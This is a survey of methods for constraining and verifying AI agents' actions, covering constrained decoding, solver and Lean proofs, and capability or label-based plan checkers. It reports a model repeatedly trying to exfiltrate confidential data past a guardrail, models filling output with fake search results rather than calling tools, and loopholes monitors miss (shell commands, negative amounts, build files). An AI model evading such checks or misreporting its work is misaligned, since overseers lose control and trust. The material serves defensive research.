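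Most of the loss disappeared when the models reasoned in ordinary text before formatting the answer. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format, although one of them did badly under some masks. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points with an XML grammar because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It had no such problem with JSON, so Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

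Other work also casts doubt on a general penalty. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In code generation, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that the effect of a constraint depended on how well it fit the task. A poorly matched constraint hurt small models most, and a well-matched one helped a small model more than a large one.

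In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, went further and proved that masking does no harm under certain conditions. They hold the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning fixed. Multiplying the masked probabilities along an answer Y of T tokens gives, for any Y in the grammar:

q(Y) = p(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is a total probability, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it can't make q(Y) smaller than p(Y). Masking therefore never lowers the probability of the right answer. The distortion only affects how much each valid answer gains, so it doesn't matter here.

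The proof assumes that the grammar allows the right answer. In the deletion example, if `delete` is right, masking raises its probability from 0.3 to 1. If asking is right but the grammar excludes it, masking lowers its probability from 0.2 to 0.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared masked and unmasked output from open models of up to 27 billion parameters, keeping the prompt and format the same. Masks that enforced both the format and known facts about the answer, such as its length, nearly always maintained or improved accuracy. Some of the gains were large because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. For example, when the prompt asked for JSON, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on a set of school mathematics problems without the mask, because almost none of its output parsed, and 86.7% with it.

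Differences in scoring help explain why Lee and colleagues found a small loss where Nguyen and colleagues found gains. Lee and colleagues tried to recover an answer from output that failed to parse, so a right answer in the wrong format could still count. Nguyen and colleagues counted valid JSON as wrong if the model wrapped it in code block markers. Their rule is closer to an agent's situation, where a strict parser would reject a malformed action. But part of the benefit they measured comes from making answers readable, and a better parser or a second attempt could provide some of that benefit too.

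Both sets of results support letting an agent's model reason in free text and applying the grammar only to the action. Nguyen and colleagues tested a way to do this in a single pass, with a special token that switches the mask on. This method added fewer than 15 tokens to the output.

### When the grammar removes the right response

Lee and colleagues warned against applying their results to function calling, where a constraint can determine which answers are possible as well as how the model writes them. Two later studies show how constraints can affect function calling.

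Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, investigated an agent that had stopped using its tools. The agent had to look up information and then report it as JSON that matched a schema, a description of the required fields. They tested seven models on such tasks with tools alone, with the schema alone and with both. With tools alone, every model called them in every session. With both, the six open-weight models never called a tool, while the closed model, GPT-5.4-mini, still did so in every session.

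They traced the cause in SGLang, a program for serving models. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that opens with `<`. The schema's grammar never allowed that character, so the mask blocked every call before it started. Requiring a tool call through the API didn't help, and neither did further training, because the mask applies after the model has computed its probabilities. The trace covers only one serving program and one style of tool call, but a similar conflict will arise wherever the active grammar doesn't allow the syntax for actions.

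The failure was hard to notice because the outputs still matched the schema. One model filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results", and others reported that a search was needed but didn't run one. Li and colleagues restored the tool calls by letting the model use its tools first and applying the schema only to a second pass that wrote the report. An agent that manages files could fail the same way, returning a well-formed report of a deletion that never happened.

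The other study, Janghoon Lee's *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), looked at declining to act. Lee gave three small Qwen3 models 200 requests that none of ten listed tools could handle, and 200 matching requests that one of the tools could. The grammar allowed the ten tool names and `None`, so a model could always decline. Each request came in English and in a Korean translation, while the tool names and instructions stayed in English. The models answered in free text of up to 256 tokens, in free text cut off after one line, or under the grammar.

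The models correctly declined unanswerable requests less often with the grammar than in free text in four of the six combinations of model and language, and clearly more often in none. The worst case was the smallest model in English, whose rate of correct declines fell from 65.0% in free text to 35.5% with the grammar. Its accuracy on requests that did need a tool rose from 26.0% to 43.0%, so the grammar had made it more likely to act whether or not it should. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, correctly declined 8.8 percentage points less often in English and showed no clear change in Korean.

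This result is compatible with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. If a model's most probable answer is exactly `None`, masking the alternatives can't displace it. But the lost refusals probably began with other words, such as "There is no suitable tool". The grammar would have blocked those words, and a tool name could then have been the most probable option left. An exploratory analysis in the study fits this explanation, because the loss became steep only when the grammar removed more than about 48% of the model's probability for the first token. A grammar therefore has to include `None`, but that may not be enough, so developers need to test how often a model declines with the mask and without it.

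### A valid action can still be the wrong one

A mask can stop a model from inventing a function, but the model still has to choose the right one. *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) tested this with 200 tasks, each offering two to four functions. The decoder wrote the most probable of the listed names, so every call named a real function. Without reasoning first, Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose the wrong function in 24.5% of tasks, and the 7B model did so in 9.5%. When the models had 32 tokens to reason before choosing, these errors fell to 1.5% and 0.0%.

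These models are small and old by late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Errors in function arguments are a more lasting problem. When Qi constrained only the function name and allowed 32 tokens of reasoning, the 7B model always chose the right function but completed only 63.5% of tasks correctly, and all the failures were in the arguments. Without the constraint and with the same amount of reasoning, it completed 82.5% correctly. Qi suggests that inserting a fixed function name into the output disturbed what the model wrote next.

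A tighter grammar can rule out some wrong arguments. If the user names two files, the runtime can build a grammar for that task in which `path` can only be one of those two, as in the toy language. The model could still swap the source and destination in `copy(foo.txt, bar.txt)` and overwrite the file the user wanted to keep. Catching that mistake requires checking what the action means, which the grammar alone can't do.

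Banning particular words is much weaker than listing the allowed actions. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and allowed only alternatives such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5 4B still conveyed the right judgment for 85.8% of reviews, compared with 94.6% without the restriction. The researchers see this as promising for content filters, but it is a reason for caution with a shell, where a model that can't write `rm` may still be able to write `find -delete`.

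### Masking compared with rejecting and retrying

The alternative to masking is to let the model write freely, check the finished output, and ask again if it is invalid. Özgü and colleagues describe this as rejection sampling. If each attempt is independent and uses the same prompt, the accepted outputs follow the correct distribution. In the example where the model usually tried to delete `notes.txt`, about 3% of accepted plans would be deletions, compared with 60% under masking. However, if a fraction s of outputs is valid, this method needs an average of 1/s attempts, which is about 2.4 in that example and 1,000 when only one output in a thousand is valid.

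Retrying doesn't solve the problem if the action language has no action for asking the user a question. Suppose the model writes `delete` with probability 0.3 and the checker rejects everything else it writes. A runtime that retries without limit always ends with a deletion. If it stops after three attempts, the chance of a deletion is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and otherwise nothing happens. A retry limit therefore lets the system stop and ask the user, which a mask doesn't do by default.

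| | Masking | Rejecting and retrying |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before each token | After a complete output |
| What it needs | Control over the model's token choices | Only the finished text |
| Rules it can enforce | Those it can apply to unfinished text | Any rule a checker can decide |
| Valid form | Guaranteed if the output finishes | Guaranteed for accepted outputs, but there may be none |
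| Distribution | Distorted | Correct if attempts are independent |

The choice of method often depends on how much access the developer has to the model. The commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested from companies other than OpenAI offered constrained decoding only for JSON, so a developer using one of them with a custom action language may have to check the finished text.

Rejection also suits rules that depend on what an agent has already done. Cheang, Hulette and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, built an agent that works out the grammars of little-known query languages. One of its rules forbids testing the same grammar twice unless the examples have changed since the last test. When the model picks an action that would break a rule, the software rejects it and prompts the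 model again. Such rules, combined with a time limit, made the agent 3.8 times faster without a statistically significant loss of precision.

A retry prompt usually includes an error message from the previous attempt, so the attempts are not independent. The message can help an honest model correct a mistake, but it also shows an adversarial model which rule to work around. Experiments on whole agents are needed to measure how often models must retry when they write typed programs.

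The two methods can also be combined, so that a mask removes malformed actions with little computation and a checker then rejects well-formed ones that break the policy. The checker should parse the finished action again even if a mask has already enforced the grammar. Otherwise the decoder, the lexer and the software that serves the model all become part of the trusted computing base.

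## How can an action be proved safe before it runs?

A parser can confirm that `delete("*.txt")` is a valid action, but it can't determine which files will be left after the action runs. To prove anything about the result in advance, a checker needs a mathematical model of the computer and an exact statement of what must not happen.

### States, actions and invariants

The usual model is a transition system. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function δ : S × A → S, which gives the state that results from running an action in a given state. Each state records only the facts about the machine that the safety rule depends on, such as which files exist or whether the agent has read anything confidential.

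An invariant is a property that should hold in every state the system can reach, such as "`notes.txt` exists". Let I(s) mean that the invariant holds in state s. A proof by induction must show that the invariant holds in the starting state and that no allowed action breaks it. The second condition means that if I(s) is true and the checker allows action a, then I(δ(s, a)) is also true, where δ(s, a) is the state after a runs. The invariant then holds after any sequence of allowed actions, however the model chooses them.

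For a given action, the checker looks for a counterexample. It asks an SMT solver whether these conditions can all be true together, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

I(s) ∧ s′ = δ(s, a) ∧ ¬I(s′)

The formula describes a permitted state s from which action a leads to a forbidden state s′. If the solver finds such a pair, the formula is satisfiable and the checker denies the action. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the checker has proved that the action cannot lead from a permitted state to a forbidden one. A sound checker must also deny the action if the solver runs out of time or stops without an answer.

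Many rules, such as "delete nothing except these two files", compare the state s before an action with the state s′ after it. The method is the same for these rules, except that the last part of the formula becomes the negation of a condition on both s and s′.

A safety check can also cover a whole session. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes using a solver to search for violations in sessions up to a fixed length, where the solver can choose every message the model sends. If the result is "unsatisfiable", no session up to that length breaks the rule, whatever the model writes, but a longer one might. *MENTOR* (2026) checks one tool call at a time, using a solver to check the call's arguments and temporal logic, a logic for rules about order, to check whether the call may come at that point.

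### A proof that deletes the wrong file

Meijer gives an example in which a correct proof approves a harmful action. A directory holds `foo.txt`, `bar.txt` and `notes.txt`, and the user asks an agent to delete the first two. The deletion tool accepts patterns, and the model proposes `delete("*.txt")` because one call is shorter than two.

Let f, b and n be true if `foo.txt`, `bar.txt` and `notes.txt` exist before the action, and let f′, b′ and n′ be the same for afterwards. Meijer first describes the tool with a single postcondition, that every file matching the pattern is gone. The task has a similar one, that `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` are gone. The checker looks for a way to run the action and still have one of the two files left (∨ means "or"):

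(f ∧ b ∧ n) ∧ (¬f′ ∧ ¬b′ ∧ ¬n′) ∧ (f′ ∨ b′)

This is unsatisfiable, because the middle part makes f′ and b′ false and the last part needs one of them to be true. The checker therefore accepts the action, and `notes.txt` disappears. The solver's result is correct, but the task's postcondition did not include `notes.txt`.

Meijer proposes giving the tool a frame condition, which states that files not matching the pattern stay unchanged. He wrongly writes that `*.txt` then fails to verify. The file `notes.txt` matches `*.txt`, so the new condition doesn't apply to it, and the formula above stays unsatisfiable. More generally, the checker may assume a tool's postconditions and frame condition when it tries to prove that a plan does what the task requires, and adding assumptions can make more plans provable but never fewer.

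To exclude the pattern, the requested task needs a frame condition of its own: every file other than `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` exists afterwards exactly if it existed before. In this directory, that means n′ = n, and the checker's question becomes:

(f ∧ b ∧ n) ∧ (¬f′ ∧ ¬b′ ∧ ¬n′) ∧ (f′ ∨ b′ ∨ n′ ≠ n)

Now the formula is satisfiable, because n is true and n′ is false. The checker rejects the action, and the counterexample identifies `notes.txt` as the problem.

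The tool's frame condition is still necessary, because without it the checker can't accept the right plan, `delete("foo.txt"); delete("bar.txt")`. The description of the second call would specify only that `bar.txt` is gone, so the solver couldn't rule out that the call had restored `foo.txt` or removed `notes.txt`.

| Frame condition on the tool | Frame condition on the task | `delete("*.txt")` | Deleting the two files by name |
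|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Accepted | Rejected |
| Yes | No | Accepted | Accepted |
| No | Yes | Rejected | Rejected |
| Yes | Yes | Rejected | Accepted |

With neither condition, the checker accepts the harmful plan and rejects the correct one.

These conditions only cover which names exist in one directory. A faulty tool that emptied `notes.txt` but kept its name would satisfy all of them, so a policy can protect file contents only if the state includes them.

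The answer also depends on which starting states the checker covers. If the directory held only `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, a check against its current contents would accept `*.txt`. That would be correct unless another process created a new `.txt` file before the deletion ran. A checker that covers every possible directory state avoids this risk, but it has to reject the pattern even when it is harmless.

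### Proof-Constrained Action

In May 2026, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, proposed a framework called executable Proof-Constrained Action, or ePCA, that puts a solver between an agent and its tools. It treats the language model as an adversary that knows all the rules. Its state is a short list of attributes relevant to security, such as the agent's privilege level or the network it is connected to. Each action passes through these steps:

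1. The model writes the action as named fields in a fixed format, and the framework rejects anything that doesn't fit.
2. A fixed set of rules, with no language model involved, translates the fields into logical constraints. The framework doesn't trust any proof the model supplies and takes the values from the action itself.
3. The solver Z3 receives the formula s ∧ ⟦j⟧ ∧ Φ, where s is the current state, ⟦j⟧ is the translated action and Φ is the set of safety rules.
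4. If the formula is satisfiable, the action runs. If it is unsatisfiable, the framework blocks it and the state stays as it was.

The first test scenario involves money transfers. The state (o, ℓ, p) records the total sent so far, the daily limit and the agent's privilege level, and it starts at (0, 500, 1). One rule requires o ≤ ℓ. Another allows a limit other than 500 only if p is at least 10. In one attack, the agent splits a large payment into small ones. If it sends 300 and then tries to send 250, the framework blocks the second transfer because the total would be 550, which is over the limit. In the other attack, the agent tries to raise the limit.

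ePCA blocked every attack and no legitimate transfer with all five models that produced results (a sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs). A conventional access-control system that judged each request separately scored 50% with four of the five, since it had no running total and missed split payments. A language model acting as judge scored between 43.3% and 100%.

In the second scenario, a single case, Kimi K2.5 spent 12 rounds trying to move confidential data from a company's internal network to the internet. The rules allowed confidential reads only from the internal network and marked the session as tainted after any such read. A tainted session could never switch to the public network. After the framework blocked its first attempt to read the database, the model switched to the internal network and read the database in round 6. The formula for its next attempt to reach the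 internet was unsatisfiable because it required the new network to be both public and not public. After several more attempts, the model gave up, describing its position as a "catch-22".

The framework took 0.44 ms per check on average, compared with about 15 seconds for the judge. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only the solver's running time and the second includes the time the judge took to generate all its text. The simple access-control check took about 0.001 ms. A solver is also expected to be fast when the state has only a few variables.

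The two scenarios tested transfers and network switches in a test environment, not kernel operations. They involved no shell patterns, file links or child processes, which could cause translation errors. Wu and colleagues present the tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a statistical measure of security.

### Asking the solver the right question

ePCA's formula differs from the counterexample search in an important way. A counterexample search asks whether the action could break a rule, and allows it only if the answer is no. ePCA asks whether the action could be consistent with the rules, and allows it if the answer is yes. When the state and the action completely determine what happens next, the two methods agree. They come apart when the description of an action leaves something open.

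Suppose a tool called `clean_up` is described as deleting `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, with no mention of `notes.txt`, which the rules protect. In a counterexample search, the checker denies the action because the solver can find a case where `notes.txt` disappears. With ePCA's formula, the action runs because the solver can find a case where `notes.txt` survives.

The transfer scenario's published definition of "modify the limit" also lacks a frame condition. It specifies the new limit and keeps the total the same, but doesn't require the agent's privilege to stay the same. Read literally, it would let the solver assume a new privilege of 10 and approve the attack. The software blocked the attack in the tests, so it presumably carries the privilege over. As written, though, the definition would make the checker accept too much, rather than too little as in the deletion example.

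### What "provable" depends on

Wu and colleagues prove that every state an agent can reach under ePCA satisfies the safety rules. The proof is an induction like the one above. A blocked action leaves the state unchanged, and an allowed action leads to a state that the solver has found consistent with the rules. The proof also depends on several assumptions, and each is hard to meet for an agent that controls an operating system.

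The most obvious weakness of such a proof is the translation of actions into logic. The proof assumes that the real action does exactly what its translation describes, with no side effects outside the model. Careful developers could come close to meeting this assumption for a tool that removes one named file, but it is false for a tool that runs shell code, because the fields of the call don't determine what the code does. Wu and colleagues want the list of actions to be short enough for people to audit every translation by hand, and they concede that open-ended tasks may leave room for attacks on the format.

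The proof also assumes complete mediation, Anderson's requirement that nothing can bypass the monitor. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) makes this assumption explicit in a similar framework for agents that test websites for security flaws. Every effect must reach the monitor, correctly described, before it happens, and a denied effect must be impossible to carry out. The paper's theorem doesn't cover effects that bypass the monitor. The monitor's location also limits which rules it can enforce. For example, one of the paper's rules allows web requests that read a page but not requests that submit data. A check in the kernel can identify which machine a process contacts, but encryption hides the type of request, so this rule has to be checked before the request is encrypted.

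The state model also has to include everything relevant to safety and match the real machine when the action runs. In ePCA's model, each action leads to one definite next state, but on a real computer other processes can change files too. And the solver checks only the rules it is given. The two printed rules for transfers don't require amounts to be positive, so unless the software enforces this elsewhere, an agent could "send" −400 and then 900 while the recorded total never exceeds 500. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier proves only that the written rules aren't violated, not that the behaviour is safe.

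A system can at least detect some errors in its model. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) compares the result of each tool call with the postcondition its checker assumed. If the result violates the postcondition, execution stops, because any proof that relied on that postcondition is no longer trustworthy. The mistaken action has already run by then, but later actions won't build on it.

So "provable" describes ePCA accurately only within its model, and Wu and colleagues call their result conditional. The zero attack rate is not evidence that the conditions hold on a real operating system.

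### What a Lean certificate adds

When a checker relies on a solver's answer, the solver becomes part of the trusted computing base, and Z3 is a large program. Lean, the proof language in which Tether's policy engine is written, can reduce the amount of trusted code because a small core program checks each step of a Lean proof. It doesn't matter whether a person, a solver or a language model found the proof. *LLM2Cert* (2026) combines the two approaches by sending each condition either directly to Lean or to a ranked list of solvers. Lean can sometimes recover a result when the solver route fails.

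*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies Lean to agents' actions. Each certificate contains the action and its arguments, the states before and after, and proofs that the precondition held, that the postcondition holds, and that the action led from one state to the other. Certificates for successive actions form a chain, each starting from the state where the previous one ended. Only the precondition check can stop an action before it runs, because the system checks the postcondition and completes the certificate afterwards.

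Koomullil tested the precondition check with GPT-5 in a file sandbox, which is much closer to operating-system work than ePCA's scenarios. The agent had nine tools, including `rm`, `mv` and `chmod`. The preconditions covered whether a path was inside the sandbox, who owned a file, how old it was and how many files the agent had already deleted. Koomullil had planned to use prompt injections, but GPT-5 ignored more than 95% of them in a preliminary check. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's runs, so that the test did not depend on the model's behaviour.

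The Lean check blocked 12 of the 18 unsafe actions (67%), and a list of forbidden text patterns blocked 5 (28%). Neither blocked any of the six legitimate actions, such as deletions. The Lean check missed its target of blocking 95% of unsafe actions. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its block rate is wide, from 44% to 89%.

In all six misses, the proof was correct and the action satisfied every precondition that Koomullil had written for it. Five were deletions that the rule permitted because they stayed within its limit of five files, and the check stopped the sixth deletion in that sequence. The other miss was an attempt to move a recently changed file, and the rule for `mv` didn't include the file's age.

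Lean removes only mistakes in reasoning from the definitions to the conclusion. For a precondition such as "this path is inside the sandbox", that reasoning is little more than a comparison, so ordinary code could reach the same decision. Lean helps more with general theorems, such as the claim that a monitor enforces every policy in a language. David and colleagues use Lean for theorems like this, but they say that it checks their formal core and not claims about deployment, such as whether the monitor sees every system call.

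### "Proof" as a record

In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, a program comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Researchers have applied the idea to code loaded into an operating system's kernel.

In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026), the proof is a bundle of records that includes a description of the action, the runtime's decisions, any human approvals, the outcome, and enough evidence to replay the decision later. The system can block an action or hold it for approval before it runs, but only if the agent's runtime allows this. With some runtimes, the system receives records only after the action has finished. Wang labels these cases "observe-only" so that nobody mistakes recording an action for controlling it.

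Such a record could show that a user approved `delete("*.txt")` at a certain time and that the deletion succeeded, but not that `notes.txt` was safe to delete.

| | Solver's verdict | Lean certificate | Receipts and approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can establish | That no state in the model leads to a violation | That a theorem follows from its definitions, or that an action met its stated conditions | Who approved an action, and what the system recorded about it |
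| What must work correctly | The solver, the translation and the monitor | Lean's core, the definitions and the monitor | The software that produced and stored the records |
| When it is available | Before the action | Precondition before, postcondition after | Partly before and partly after, or only after |

### The case for provable guardrails

The best-known argument for building AI safety on proofs is in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). Finding a proof can require searching an enormous number of possibilities, but a program of about 300 lines can check any proof written in the language Metamath. People can therefore let an AI they don't trust write both a plan and a proof that the plan is safe, as long as the AI doesn't write the proof checker. However intelligent the AI is, it can't prove a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro want such guardrails around computers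 and physical equipment, such as drones and machines that make DNA.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proving systems safe is the only path to controllable AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They infer that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This is a good reason to want a proof, but it is weaker than the title of their paper suggests. The theorem applies to a formal description of the computer, and a system can be safe before anyone has found the proof. They accept the second point, but answer that without an explicit proof, people would have to rely on beliefs and evidence that a hostile AI could manipulate.

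In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof about a description of the world may not hold in the world itself. One example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that certain bugs wouldn't make the software fail, but the proof didn't cover winds, broken transistors or whether the landing would succeed. Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but sees much less reason to expect it to help build accurate models. It is also unclear how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the method moves the problem to whether the model matches reality, and that the effort might be better spent studying specific threats directly.

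The objection has less force for file operations than for Dickson's main examples, which are biological, because people designed filesystems and documented their rules, whereas nobody has a complete rulebook for the human body. But software has a version of the problem too. A commenter on Dickson's post imagines a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database on another computer and triggers an unknown bug there. A checker would need a model of that database, including the bug, to rule this out.

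Nora Ammann defends a related family of proposals against these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main point is that a model can be inexact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do, even if it also allows for things the system would never do. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. In the deletion example, if it is unclear whether `*.txt` will match hidden files, the checker can require the rule to hold in both cases. This only works if the checker searches for counterexamples. A check like ePCA's, which needs just one acceptable outcome, would permit the deletion even if the rule held in only one of the cases.

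Ammann adds that a monitor can compare the running system with the model's predictions and switch the system to a more cautious mode when they diverge. She also notes that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where people can inspect them.

Her reply works well when developers know what they are uncertain about, but it doesn't help much with the database bug. An overapproximation that covered unknown bugs in other people's software would have to include almost every possible effect for almost any request, so the checker would reject nearly all requests. In the same discussion, Omohundro answers that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems that can be verified.

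The designers of a formal action language can leave out actions whose effects they can't model, or send them to a person for approval. Deleting a named file in one directory is a good candidate for proof if the checker controls all access to that file and nothing changes between the check and the deletion. For a request to someone else's server, a checker can prove which machine the agent contacts and perhaps which data it sends, but not what the server will do with it.

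## How can a whole program or plan be checked?

Suppose a policy lets an agent read `secret/key.txt` to test some software, and also lets it send data to a web server to report the results. A checker that checks one action at a time accepts both, so the agent can read the key and then send it to the server. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* points out that a sandbox doesn't stop this either. Each action is permitted, and the harm comes from passing data from one to the other.

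A checker can prevent the leak by forbidding all sending once the agent has read a secret. The ePCA network test used a rule like this. The rule is simple, but it blocks an agent that reads the key and then sends an unrelated status report. Information-flow control is more precise because it tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. But in the usual agent loop, the runtime adds the file's contents to the model's prompt, and anything the model writes after that could contain the key in some form.

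The model can avoid this problem by writing a program that processes the secret without showing it to the model. A checker can then read the whole program before it runs and work out where each value could go.

### TACIT: permissions in the types

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* presents TACIT, a system that runs each piece of Scala code an agent submits only if it compiles. The compiler gives each type a capture set, which lists the capabilities that a value of that type might use. If `f` is a capability for a file, a function that writes a string to that file has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. It takes a `String`, returns no useful value (`Unit`) and may use `f`. A function of type `String -> Unit` is called pure because its capture set is empty, so it can't write to a file, use the network or print.

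TACIT puts the contents of secret files in a container called `Classified`. A program works on the contents mainly through an operation called `map`, which applies a pure function to them and puts the result in a new container. The compiler accepts this program:

```
val size = requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val key = readClassified("/project/secret/key.txt")
  key.map(text => text.length)
}
println(size)
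```

The first line gives the code inside the braces a capability for the directory `/project`, and `readClassified` uses that capability to read the key into a container. The function inside `map` only counts characters, so its capture set is empty. The result is a number, still in a container. When the program prints it, the user's terminal shows the number, but the model receives only `Classified(****)`.

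The next program has permission to use both the directory and the network, with `hosts` and `url` defined earlier, but the compiler rejects it:

```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  requestNetwork(hosts) {
    val key = readClassified("/project/secret/key.txt")
    key.map(text => httpPost(url, text))
  }
}
```

The function inside `map` calls `httpPost`, which needs the network capability `net`, so the function's type is `String ->{net} String`. Since `map` requires a function with an empty capture set, the types don't match and nothing runs. In the paper's tests, an agent tried to print a GitHub key inside `map` and got the same kind of error. The compiler would accept a program that sent a fixed status message outside `map`, even if the program had also read the key.

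The library and the compiler both check access to ordinary files. When the program runs, the library rejects any path outside the requested directory. The compiler prevents the file capability from leaving the block in braces, so a program can't store an open file and use it later. The program chooses the directory itself, so only the library can limit which directories it may request.

None of this would work if code could hide a capability from the compiler, as ordinary Scala allows. For example, a type cast can make the compiler treat a function as pure even though it uses the network. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in Scala's "safe mode", which bans unchecked casts and pattern matches, annotations that switch off checks, a module of unsafe features, and reflection (finding and calling code by name at run time). Safe mode also turns on capture checking and tracking of null values,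 and it allows global objects and functions only if they are safe themselves. Library authors can mark a component as assumed safe, but then they are responsible for checking it.

The compiler checks what each function could use without predicting what it will do, so the agent's code can include any kind of loop or recursion. But the compiler also rejects some harmless code. For example, if the function inside `map` sent the key only when the key's length was negative, it would never send anything, but the compiler would still reject it.

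### Where TACIT's guarantee ends

The largest gap is external commands. Once a TACIT program starts another program, the compiler has no control over what that program does. If the library permits `python`, a Python script could open `key.txt` directly and send it anywhere the operating system allows. The only protection left is the list of permitted commands, so the paper recommends keeping the list short and adding a sandbox.

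Even a short list of permitted commands can allow a great deal. The paper gives `git diff` and the build tool `sbt` as examples of safe commands. But the published library grants permission by command name, so without a further check, a program allowed to run `git diff` can also run `git push`. And `sbt` runs code from the project's build files, so an agent that can edit those files can make `sbt` do almost anything.

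TACIT also doesn't check whether a permitted action is the one the user wanted. Its guarantee doesn't cover covert signals such as timing, where a function runs longer if the secret begins with a certain letter.

The trusted computing base consists of the Scala compiler, the library, the software that runs the compiled code and, if the program uses one, a local language model that may read secrets. Machine-checked proofs show that the basic type system behind capture checking is sound, but the paper leaves a proof for safe mode to future work. No secret reached the agent's output in the paper's security tests, which supports the design but can't replace that proof.

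### LACUNA: checking code written halfway through a program

A TACIT program has to contain the function that will process a secret before anyone knows the secret's contents. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a program leave a gap, written `agent[T](task)`. When execution reaches the gap, a model writes code for the task, and the compiler checks that the code fits there and returns a value of type `T`. The code can use only the variables, tools and capabilities available at that point.

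If the gap is inside `map`, a trusted local model can look at the secret and write code suited to it, such as different code for a contract than for an invoice. The compiler still requires the new code to be pure, so the code can't send the contents anywhere.

If the compiler rejects the code the model writes to fill a gap, none of that code runs, and the model can try again using the error message. But the program has already run up to the gap, so a task can still stop half done. The program may also never finish, because the new code can contain further gaps.

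The check limits the model to capabilities the developer has made available, but an attacker may still be able to misuse those. When Zhao and colleagues tested 949 prompt injections, seven succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini.

### SPA: a small language for plans

TACIT and LACUNA use a full programming language. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, have the model write a plan in a much smaller one. For each request, the model writes one complete plan before any tool runs. It never sees what the tools return, so text in a web page or file can't change the plan. A plan has six types of step:

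| Step | What it does | How labels affect it |
|---|---|---|
| `retrieve` | Loads a result saved during an earlier request | The result keeps its old label |
| `tool` | Calls an external tool | The checker rejects the plan if the inputs break the tool's policy |
| `q-llm` | Has an isolated model with no tools read or summarise text | The output gets the combined label of its inputs |
| `display` | Shows something to the user | The system hides any item the user may not see |
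| `condition` | Chooses between two branches | Both branches inherit the condition's label |
| `loop` | Repeats steps for each item in a collection | The steps inherit the collection's label |

Each label has two parts, one for how confidential a value is and one for how far it can be trusted (its integrity). When a step combines values with labels (c₁, i₁) and (c₂, i₂), the result has the label:

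(c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

With simple ordered levels, data combined from two sources gets the higher of their two confidentiality levels and the lower of their two trust levels. A plan may call a tool with this data only if the tool is allowed to receive data at that confidentiality level and the data is trusted enough for the tool.

Take a plan that reads a key and sends a summary of it:

```
1. tool    read_secret("key.txt")   -> x
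2. q-llm   summarise x              -> y
3. tool    send(y)
```

Suppose `read_secret` returns data labelled Secret, and `send` accepts only Public data. Then x is Secret, and so is y, because a summary inherits the label of its source. The checker finds the error at step 3 and rejects the plan before any step runs.

Labels also pass through conditions. If a plan sends "hello" only when the key begins with A, the message's arrival reveals that first letter, even though the text is harmless. The `send` step inherits the label Secret from the condition, so the checker rejects this plan too.

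The language leaves out arithmetic, text templates, user-defined functions and open-ended loops. Conditions can make only simple comparisons, so a plan has to express "and" and "or" by placing one condition inside another. If a user wants to delete files more than 30 days old, a tool or the isolated model has to work out their ages.

These omissions make every dependency between steps visible in the plan's text. The checker goes through each step once, including both branches of every condition. It can check a loop's body just once because variables created there disappear after each round and can't carry labels into the next. The check therefore always finishes, although Girrens and Wang don't state a formal theorem.

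The labels are rather coarse for work with files. Each tool has one minimum label for everything it returns, so a general `read_file` tool would have to treat every file as secret or risk leaking the secret ones. The labels are also attached to values within SPA, not to files on disk, so a secret can lose its label if a plan writes it to a file with one tool and reads it back with another, unless the tools' policies prevent this.

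### SOTERIA: a verified plan and a monitor

SPA's rules limit where data may go. SOTERIA can also enforce rules about which actions must come before or after others. He and colleagues have a language model draft these rules from policy documents, and people then check and correct them.

One of their rules for file tasks requires an agent to read a file or list its directory before deleting it. A simplified version is:

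for every call c that deletes a file, there is an earlier call c′ that listed the file's directory

Other rules require a value to come from a particular source. For instance, an airline agent must take the refund amount from the reservation record rather than make it up.

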